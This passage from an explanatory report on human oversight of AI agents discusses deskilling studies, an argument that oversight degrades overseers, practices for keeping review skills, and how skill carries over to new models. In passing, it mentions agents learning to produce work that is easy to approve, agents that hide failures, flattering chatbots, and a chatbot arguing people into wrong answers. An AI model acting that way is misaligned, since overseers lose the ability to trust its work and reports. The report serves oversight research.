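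Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because an agent's user doesn't have to think about what to ask for at each step. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who used a coding agent understood the resulting code less well than people who used a chatbot. Chatbot users who asked for snippets, design advice or help with syntax tended to understand more than those who asked the chatbot to write the code for them.

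### Doctors who already had the skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether colonoscopies done without AI changed after four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then used the system on some days and not on others.

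The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

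This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or endoscopists may have hurried. The researchers could not check for hurrying because they had no record of how long each inspection took.

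The results for examinations with AI are consistent with more than one explanation. In the later period, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, still a lower share than they had found without AI in the earlier period. This could be because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because endoscopists had become less attentive and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. Critics point to differences between patients, the small number of endoscopists, and the lack of a clear decline in two other measures, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas found per examination did fall by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, though this could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed almost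 the same, but they were so rare that the study could easily have missed a fall of a fifth in those too.

Even if AI caused the decline, the endoscopists may not have lost any knowledge, since three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI may become less motivated and focused when they work without it. An overseer with this problem needs help staying attentive rather than relearning the subject.

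### Following people for longer

If using AI reduces the skill itself, unaided performance should stay low after the AI is removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

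| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was reliably better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work.

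The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a lasting loss, though. We calculate from its margin of error that the experienced group's true rate after AI use could have been anywhere from about 23% to 31%, so a fall of five percentage points is still possible. Inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI but showed no clear sign of learning from it. Some did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and the group would have gained experience during the study even without AI, so it is hard to tell what the AI contributed.

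Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady over three years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill after using AI. The medical evidence is therefore too limited to show that using AI generally makes experts worse at working without it.

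Studies of students are larger but concern people who are still learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes research by Strömberg and colleagues, who used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. They estimated that those who adopted AI got higher marks for homework but lower ones in closed-book exams. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who adopted it may have differed in other ways.

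The same paper describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people judged claims with an AI's help. They did better while they had help, but the judgements they made before receiving it did not detectably improve from week to week. The study had no comparison group without AI.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reports questionnaires that 95 software engineers completed twice, six months apart. Their work shifted modestly towards verification, but nobody tested what they could do without AI.

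### The argument that oversight erodes itself

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of agents weakens the abilities overseers need. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has several steps, and only some of the evidence comes from agents.

| Step in the argument | Main evidence | Does it come from agents? |
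|---|---|---|
| Agents produce more than people can follow, so people approve work without looking closely | Interviews with developers, users' own accounts, and research on other decision aids | Partly |
| People who leave the thinking to AI lose critical judgement and knowledge of their subject | The Polish colonoscopy study, surveys, and a study of people who wrote essays with a chatbot | No |
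| Overseers then rely on shortcuts, such as taking passing tests as proof | Interviews with developers, and studies of how people judge chatbot answers | Yes for the shortcuts, but not for what causes them |
| People who rarely need to intervene lose track of what the system is doing | Research on older automation, and developers' accounts | Partly |
| Companies train new agents on careless approvals, so the agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve | Studies of flattering chatbots and of agents that hide failures | Only for parts of the step |

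The second step is crucial, but there is no direct evidence for it from work with agents. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Mitchell and colleagues cite, show that developers take shortcuts and sometimes lose touch with their code. But the interviews took place at one point in time, so they can't show that those developers used to be better at catching errors. Developers may skim because they have too much to review, not because they have forgotten how to review properly.

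In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, which did involve an agent, testers caught fewer commands late in a session than early on. But a decline within one session is more likely to reflect tiredness or habituation than lost knowledge, and a break might reverse it.

Mitchell and colleagues present the last step as a potential danger. It could make agents harder to supervise even if people's skills stayed the same. To show that it happens, researchers would have to train one agent on careless approvals and another on careful ones, then compare how often overseers catch each agent's mistakes.

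Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it works. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. A better way to find out would be to follow overseers for several years and test their sensitivity regularly.

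### Which knowledge an overseer can do without

People can use AI and still do the thinking themselves. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Students with unrestricted AI did better in practice than students who had never had AI, but did worse than them later, when working without it. A version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. This result and the different ways people used the assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggest that people can use AI without giving up much learning.

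Some knowledge may also stop being useful. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz because people can easily use AI or a web search to correct mistakes in syntax, the grammar of a programming language. They expect remembering syntax to matter less as AI writes more code, but reading code, debugging and understanding concepts to remain important for supervision.

A practical way to decide what an overseer needs to remember is to check whether something else would reliably catch the error. If the agent leaves out a bracket, the program won't run, so the overseer doesn't need to remember where brackets go. But if the agent misunderstands the club's refund rules, the program will still run and may pass its tests, so the overseer needs to know those rules, or at least know that they need checking and where to find them.

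An overseer's ability to work without AI matters even if AI is always available, because the overseer has to notice what the agent got wrong, and the agent can't be relied on for that. A second AI system might catch some of those errors, but the overseer still has to catch the ones both systems miss. By contrast, it is reasonable to think that a doctor's unaided skill at colonoscopy is unimportant if the AI is reliable and always available, because what matters to patients is how many growths the doctor and the AI find together.

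It isn't always clear which knowledge overseers still need. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who rated themselves more skilled in Python resolved more silent defects, but the study doesn't show which part of their knowledge helped. They may have known the language's rules better, or had more practice at thinking of unusual cases. Until someone separates these explanations, it would be risky to assume that overseers can forget how to do everything an agent does well.

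### Three ways to keep the knowledge

An overseer can do some tasks without AI, predict the solution before seeing the agent's, or explain the output afterwards. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand and one hour with an agent, including the review. Doing it by hand then takes two extra hours, while predicting or explaining adds five minutes.

| Practice | Time for ten tasks | Most relevant evidence | What remains unknown |
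|---|---|---|---|
| All ten with the agent, no extra practice | 10 hours | | |
| One of the ten done unaided | 12 hours | People who learned Trio without AI did better on the quiz | Whether occasional unaided work keeps experts' skills up |
| Predicting all ten solutions | 10 hours 50 minutes | People who asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves learned well | Whether a brief prediction is enough |
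| Explaining all ten outputs | 10 hours 50 minutes | The two people who asked questions about finished code scored highest | Whether it works for more than a few motivated people |

**Doing some tasks unaided** gives people practice at the whole job, including the decisions that a reviewer can overlook. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for maintaining expertise, and it fits Bainbridge's argument that people can retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it. It also takes the most time, and managers can't assume that people will comply. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite stricter warnings.

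In the Polish study, the endoscopists still did nearly half of the examinations without AI after it was introduced. If AI caused their decline, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. An overseer's unaided tasks should therefore come with feedback, for example from a thorough set of tests that they see only after finishing. The tasks should also involve the knowledge needed to catch silent defects, since an experienced programmer would learn very little from writing another simple loop by hand.

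**Predicting the solution** means writing down what correct work should do before opening the agent's version. For the billing function, the overseer might write, "Approved charges add, refunds subtract, cancelled charges do nothing. A charge of 40 and a refund of 40 leaves zero." The overseer doesn't need to write any code. If the agent's function returns something else, either the agent has made a mistake or the overseer has misunderstood the rules.

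Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people who see a machine's answer first tend to be drawn towards it. They also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. And people don't always stand by their first answer. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, many students who had confidently given the right answer gave in when the chatbot argued for a wrong one. An overseer whose prediction differs from the agent's result should test which is right instead of asking the agent to justify its result.

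**Explaining the output** happens after the agent has finished. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who asked questions about generated code took 4.5 minutes longer on average than people who only had the AI write it, and scored 86% compared with 39%. This is a promising gain for a few extra minutes, but the comparison involves only six people, who chose their own approach.

An agent's explanation of its code may repeat any mistake in the code, so the overseer should explain the code in their own words and then run it to check that explanation. The explanation should say what the code does in specific cases. "When the status is refund, the function skips the charge" reveals a defect that "this function adds up a member's charges" hides.

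The best choice depends on what the overseer already knows. Someone new to a library or a billing system should probably do the first few tasks themselves, asking AI about concepts, because they can't yet predict what a good solution looks like. An experienced overseer can predict most solutions before reading them and ask for explanations only when the code is unfamiliar. If they can no longer say in advance what the agent's work should do, they should do the next task of that kind by hand.

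## Whether the skill carries over to new tasks and new models

An overseer who has learned to review billing functions may soon have to review a booking system, a new model's code or a research plan. Psychologists call it transfer when skill gained on one kind of task, error or agent carries over to another. Transfer matters because no practice set can cover everything an overseer will have to judge.

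The smallest change for an overseer is a new task in the same field, with the same agent. The change is bigger when a company replaces the model behind the agent, because the errors may differ even though the tasks stay the same. Overseers may also move to work where nobody can readily establish whether the output is correct. The table lists what we might expect to carry over in each case, based on prediction rather than findings.

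| What the overseer has learned | New task, same agent | New model | Work nobody can readily check |
|---|---|---|---|
| To ask what the tests leave out | Useful | Useful | Useful only as a broader question about missing evidence |
| To compare the output with the description, clause by clause | Useful | Useful | Reveals omissions, but not poor judgement |
| To work out an example and run it | Useful | Useful | Often impossible |
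| That this agent often mishandles dates | Useful if the task involves dates | Possibly misleading | Of little use |

The first three rows describe checking habits, which don't depend on which agent did the work. The last row describes knowledge of one agent's typical mistakes, which saves time while it remains true but can go out of date without the overseer noticing.

### New tasks in the same field

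There is some evidence that skills carry over to similar tasks. People who were weaker at matching faces and practised with feedback did better on new photos taken under different conditions. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues also improved on tasks they had not seen before, although that study had no comparison group.

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) studied people who supervised a translation system. The 45 participants worked through 16 passages of spoken French with machine translations into English. For each sentence, they could accept the translation or request a professional one. A computer program then used the resulting English text to answer a question. Participants earned up to 12 points for a correct answer, with a deduction for each sentence replaced, and lost six points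 if they missed the error that misled the program. Eleven of the 16 passages contained such an error.

Every passage was new, so nobody could improve by remembering earlier answers. People with intermediate or fluent French scored better as they went on. People with basic French did not, and they requested more and more professional translations, apparently to avoid the penalty. This looks like a lower flagging threshold with no gain in sensitivity, which fits the idea that practice helps only people who know enough about the subject.

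The groups had just 13 to 18 people each, and no comparison group worked without feedback. The researchers assigned people to groups partly by how well they rated translations during the study, so the better groups may have contained better judges as well as better French speakers.

Participants relied mostly on surface cues, such as incomplete English sentences. These cues probably work for other languages and translation systems too, but they don't help people catch a mistranslation that reads smoothly, and a better system may produce more of those. Highlighting the errors raised people's accuracy but also encouraged them to depend on the highlights, which limited what they learned about the system.

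### A better model with unfamiliar errors

Two papers from 2019, before today's language models existed, showed how people learn where an AI goes wrong and what happens when the AI changes. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had people play a game in which an AI called Marvin classified objects on a factory assembly line as defective or not. Players gained 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also ask for the correct answer, which earned them nothing.

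The researchers chose the correct labels at random, so players could learn only when to distrust Marvin, not how to label the objects themselves. Marvin might, for instance, be wrong about every small circle. Players gradually worked out such patterns from the feedback. One learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour didn't matter.

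Simple, consistent patterns were easiest to learn. In one less consistent version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the others. Players barely improved, and only about half made the best choice even late in the game. The researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players, to remove people who weren't trying, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

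In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues updated Marvin halfway through a 150-round game, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players did better than before when the update introduced no new kinds of error, but when it introduced errors on objects where they had learned to trust Marvin, they did worse than players whose Marvin was not updated. Their results eventually levelled off again as they learned the new pattern.

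These players could not examine the objects, so the experiment tested only their knowledge of Marvin's mistakes. An overseer of a coding agent can also read and run the code, and those skills should remain useful after the model is updated. But an overseer with limited time has to choose what to read closely, and may base that choice on what the old model got wrong.

Suppose an agent writes 2,000 functions, half for dates and half for billing. It gets 90% right, and 180 of its 200 defective functions are in the date code. The overseer knows this, so they check the date code carefully and skim the billing code. They catch 80% of the defects in code they check carefully and 10% in code they skim. Then a new model raises the agent's accuracy to 95%.

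| | Old model | New model, same pattern | New model, errors have moved | Errors have moved and overseer has adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects in date code | 180 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Defects in billing code | 20 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Defects caught | 146 | 73 | 17 | 73 |
| Defects missed | 54 | 27 | 83 | 27 |
| Catch rate | 73% | 73% | 17% | 73% |

If the errors move to the billing code, the agent makes half as many, but the overseer misses 83 instead of 54 because they are closely reading the wrong code. Their skill at finding defects in code they read closely has not declined.

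This would be hard to notice from everyday feedback. If a quarter of missed defects surface later, the overseer would know about roughly 160 defects with the old model and 38 with the new one. The agent would seem to make about three-quarters fewer defects, which might persuade the overseer to check even less.

Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score to warn developers about such updates:

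compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In one test, on predicting which hospital patients would die, a model trained on more data was more accurate overall but had a compatibility score of only 40%. One suggested remedy is to train new models with an extra penalty for errors the old version did not make. This often made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, though the loss grew at higher levels of compatibility.

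Even when the score is high, the overseer may miss new errors. In the example above, the new model gets at least 1,700 of the old model's 1,800 correct functions right, a score of at least 94%, but most of its new errors are in the code the overseer skims. Developers would need to report the score separately for each kind of task, and overseers would need to check the scores for the kinds they no longer review closely.

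### What happens when a language model changes

The evidence from language models is less direct. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. People estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people saw no reason to change their estimate.

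The researchers used these judgements to predict which questions people would trust various models with. When the stakes were high, larger models could do worse than smaller ones on those questions, because people became overconfident after seeing a few good answers. For example, someone who saw a model solve a hard calculus problem might assume it could solve all the easier ones. These were predictions about people's choices, and the models are now old. But an overseer could make the same mistake by deciding, after a few impressive results from a new model, that its routine work no longer needs checking.

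People seem to adjust some habits when they know they are using a different model. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, examined the chat records of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. These users had settled into a few ways of phrasing requests, but began to vary their phrasing again after the switch. This is encouraging because people who explore might also discover new errors. However, the study did not measure whether the users caught any, and they had chosen the new model themselves.

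An overseer may not know what an update has changed, or even that one has happened. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this problem update opacity and argues that it may leave people working with an outdated understanding of the system for longer.

A team can shorten that period by checking a random sample of the work it has learned to trust. In the billing example, the defect rate rose from 2% to 9%. Someone who thoroughly checked 50 billing functions after the update would find at least three defects about 84% of the time, compared with about 8% if the rate had stayed at 2%. Until the results are in, the overseer should spread their attention more evenly than they did with the old model.

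### Drawing conclusions from a few errors

An overseer who moves to harder work must judge how much to rely on an agent there, often from errors seen on easier work. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied how people use such evidence. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

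Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids did not differ reliably between errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and errors on hard ones (25 cents), although the researchers had expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more.

People seem to have underreacted to the number of errors. A tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 45 cents per attempt, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25, so the gap should have been 20 cents instead of 6. The comparison is rough because participants wrote their own instructions for the tool and may have disliked the risk of losing money.

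The experiment does not show whether people learned where the tool failed. Someone who had learned that it failed on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving their average bid unchanged. The experiment also did not test whether people could find errors, because participants were told which attempts had failed. For overseers, knowing where an agent fails and being able to find its errors matter more than how much they would pay to use it.

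### When the answer is beyond the overseer

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could correct a language model, GPT-5-mini, on difficult questions. They assembled 1,886 items, including science problems, factual questions, long texts and conversations that might involve deception. More than 420 people without specialist training took part.

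On the main test set, the model got 69% of the items right and the majority vote of the human participants got 50%. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of items, so people had few chances to improve on the model's answers.

The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the items where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 percentage points where the model's main answer was right but only 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. About two-thirds of the overall improvement therefore came from items the model got right.

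This suggests that the answers helped people agree with the model more than they helped them catch its mistakes. But the test had only 122 items, and we estimate from the published p-values that the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. People also tended to favour the first answer they saw, even when the second was correct, so a different display might work better.

The experiment did not train anyone, so it can't show whether practice would help. It does show that practice would have to improve how well overseers catch the model's errors, because an overseer who only gets better at recognising good answers will score higher on a test like this one without catching any more errors.

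### Practising on work that can be checked

Overseers can't get reliable feedback on some work, such as research plans, but they could practise on well-understood tasks first, such as finding seeded errors in code, and then apply the skill to the harder work. This is reasonable if the same cues reveal errors in both kinds of work, and if overseers can still use those cues when no test can confirm an error.

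Some cues probably carry over between coding and research. A function that ignores refunds and a research plan that ignores one of the sponsor's requirements both leave out part of the task description. In either kind of work, an agent may also claim more than its evidence supports. Everyday experience may also supply useful cues, since untrained people in the study by Xu and colleagues noticed some signs of sabotage that resembled ordinary fraud.

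Other errors have no counterpart in code. For example, a plan can meet every requirement and still address a question that isn't worth answering. An overseer who has learned from code that complete work is usually correct might even trust such a plan too much.

How much of the improvement carries over depends on how many of the defects in the new task show the cues the overseer has learned. Suppose an overseer catches 20% of all defects before practice. Practice teaches them one cue, and they then catch 60% of the defects that show it but still only 20% of the rest. If 80% of the defects in code show the cue, their catch rate for code rises to 52%. If only 20% of the defects in research plans show it, their catch rate for plans rises to 28%. The gain is 32 percentage points on code but only 8 on plans, so a manager who saw only the code result might overestimate the improvement on plans.

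The overseer also can't test a research plan by running it on a well-chosen input. Practice that mainly teaches people to design tests may therefore help less with such work than practice in which they must judge some outputs by reading alone.

A possible way around this is to break the hard work into parts that someone can check. Xu and colleagues tested a similar approach, in which the model divided each item into smaller questions and people answered those where the model's confidence was low. Accuracy on long texts rose by 25 percentage points, but the approach failed on all 17 deception items in the test. For a conversation about gardening, for instance, the model produced questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

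Overseers who practise for months on the checkable parts of research plans might likewise approve a plan without asking whether its central idea makes sense. They therefore need a separate question about the work as a whole.

### A test of transfer

Researchers could find out how far the skill carries over by training people to oversee one set of tasks and testing them on harder ones. The harder tasks must have answers that the researchers know but the overseers can't establish by their own checking. For example, programmers without statistical training could review data analyses in which a statistician has found or planted an error.

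The researchers should first give the items to similar people with the same time and tools, to confirm that the items are hard enough. An item is too easy if these people can often work out the correct answer themselves. It is also unsuitable if specialists disagree about the answer.

Researchers would then randomly divide the overseers into two groups. Both groups would review the same practice outputs, but only one would be told which of its judgements were wrong and which cues it had missed. Before and after practice, everyone would take four short tests without feedback, with different items each time.

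| Test | What a larger gain with feedback would suggest |
|---|---|
| New functions by the same model | The skill carries over to new tasks in the same field |
| Similar functions by a different model | It does not depend only on knowing one model's mistakes |
| Hard analyses whose errors share cues with the practice set | Overseers can use those cues in work they can't check |
| Hard analyses whose errors have other cues | They have learned something more general |

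Researchers should sort the errors by cue before the experiment begins. Otherwise, they could see which errors people caught and then decide that those were the ones with shared cues. Each test should also include correct outputs, because greater suspicion after practice could easily be mistaken for transfer on hard items.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose practice with feedback raises the catch rate on hard items from 30% to 40%. By the usual formula, detecting that improvement takes about 350 judgements of defective items per group, or 35 people who judge ten each. But judgements by the same person tend to be alike, and if the correlation between them is 0.1, each group needs about 67 people.

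Even a clear gain would be measured on items that a specialist can check, and there is some work that even specialists cannot check. For research plans and forecasts, the researchers could record overseers' judgements now and score them years later, when the outcomes are known. They would need many plans, and the model that wrote them would probably be obsolete by then. The scores could still show whether practising on code had helped people judge research.
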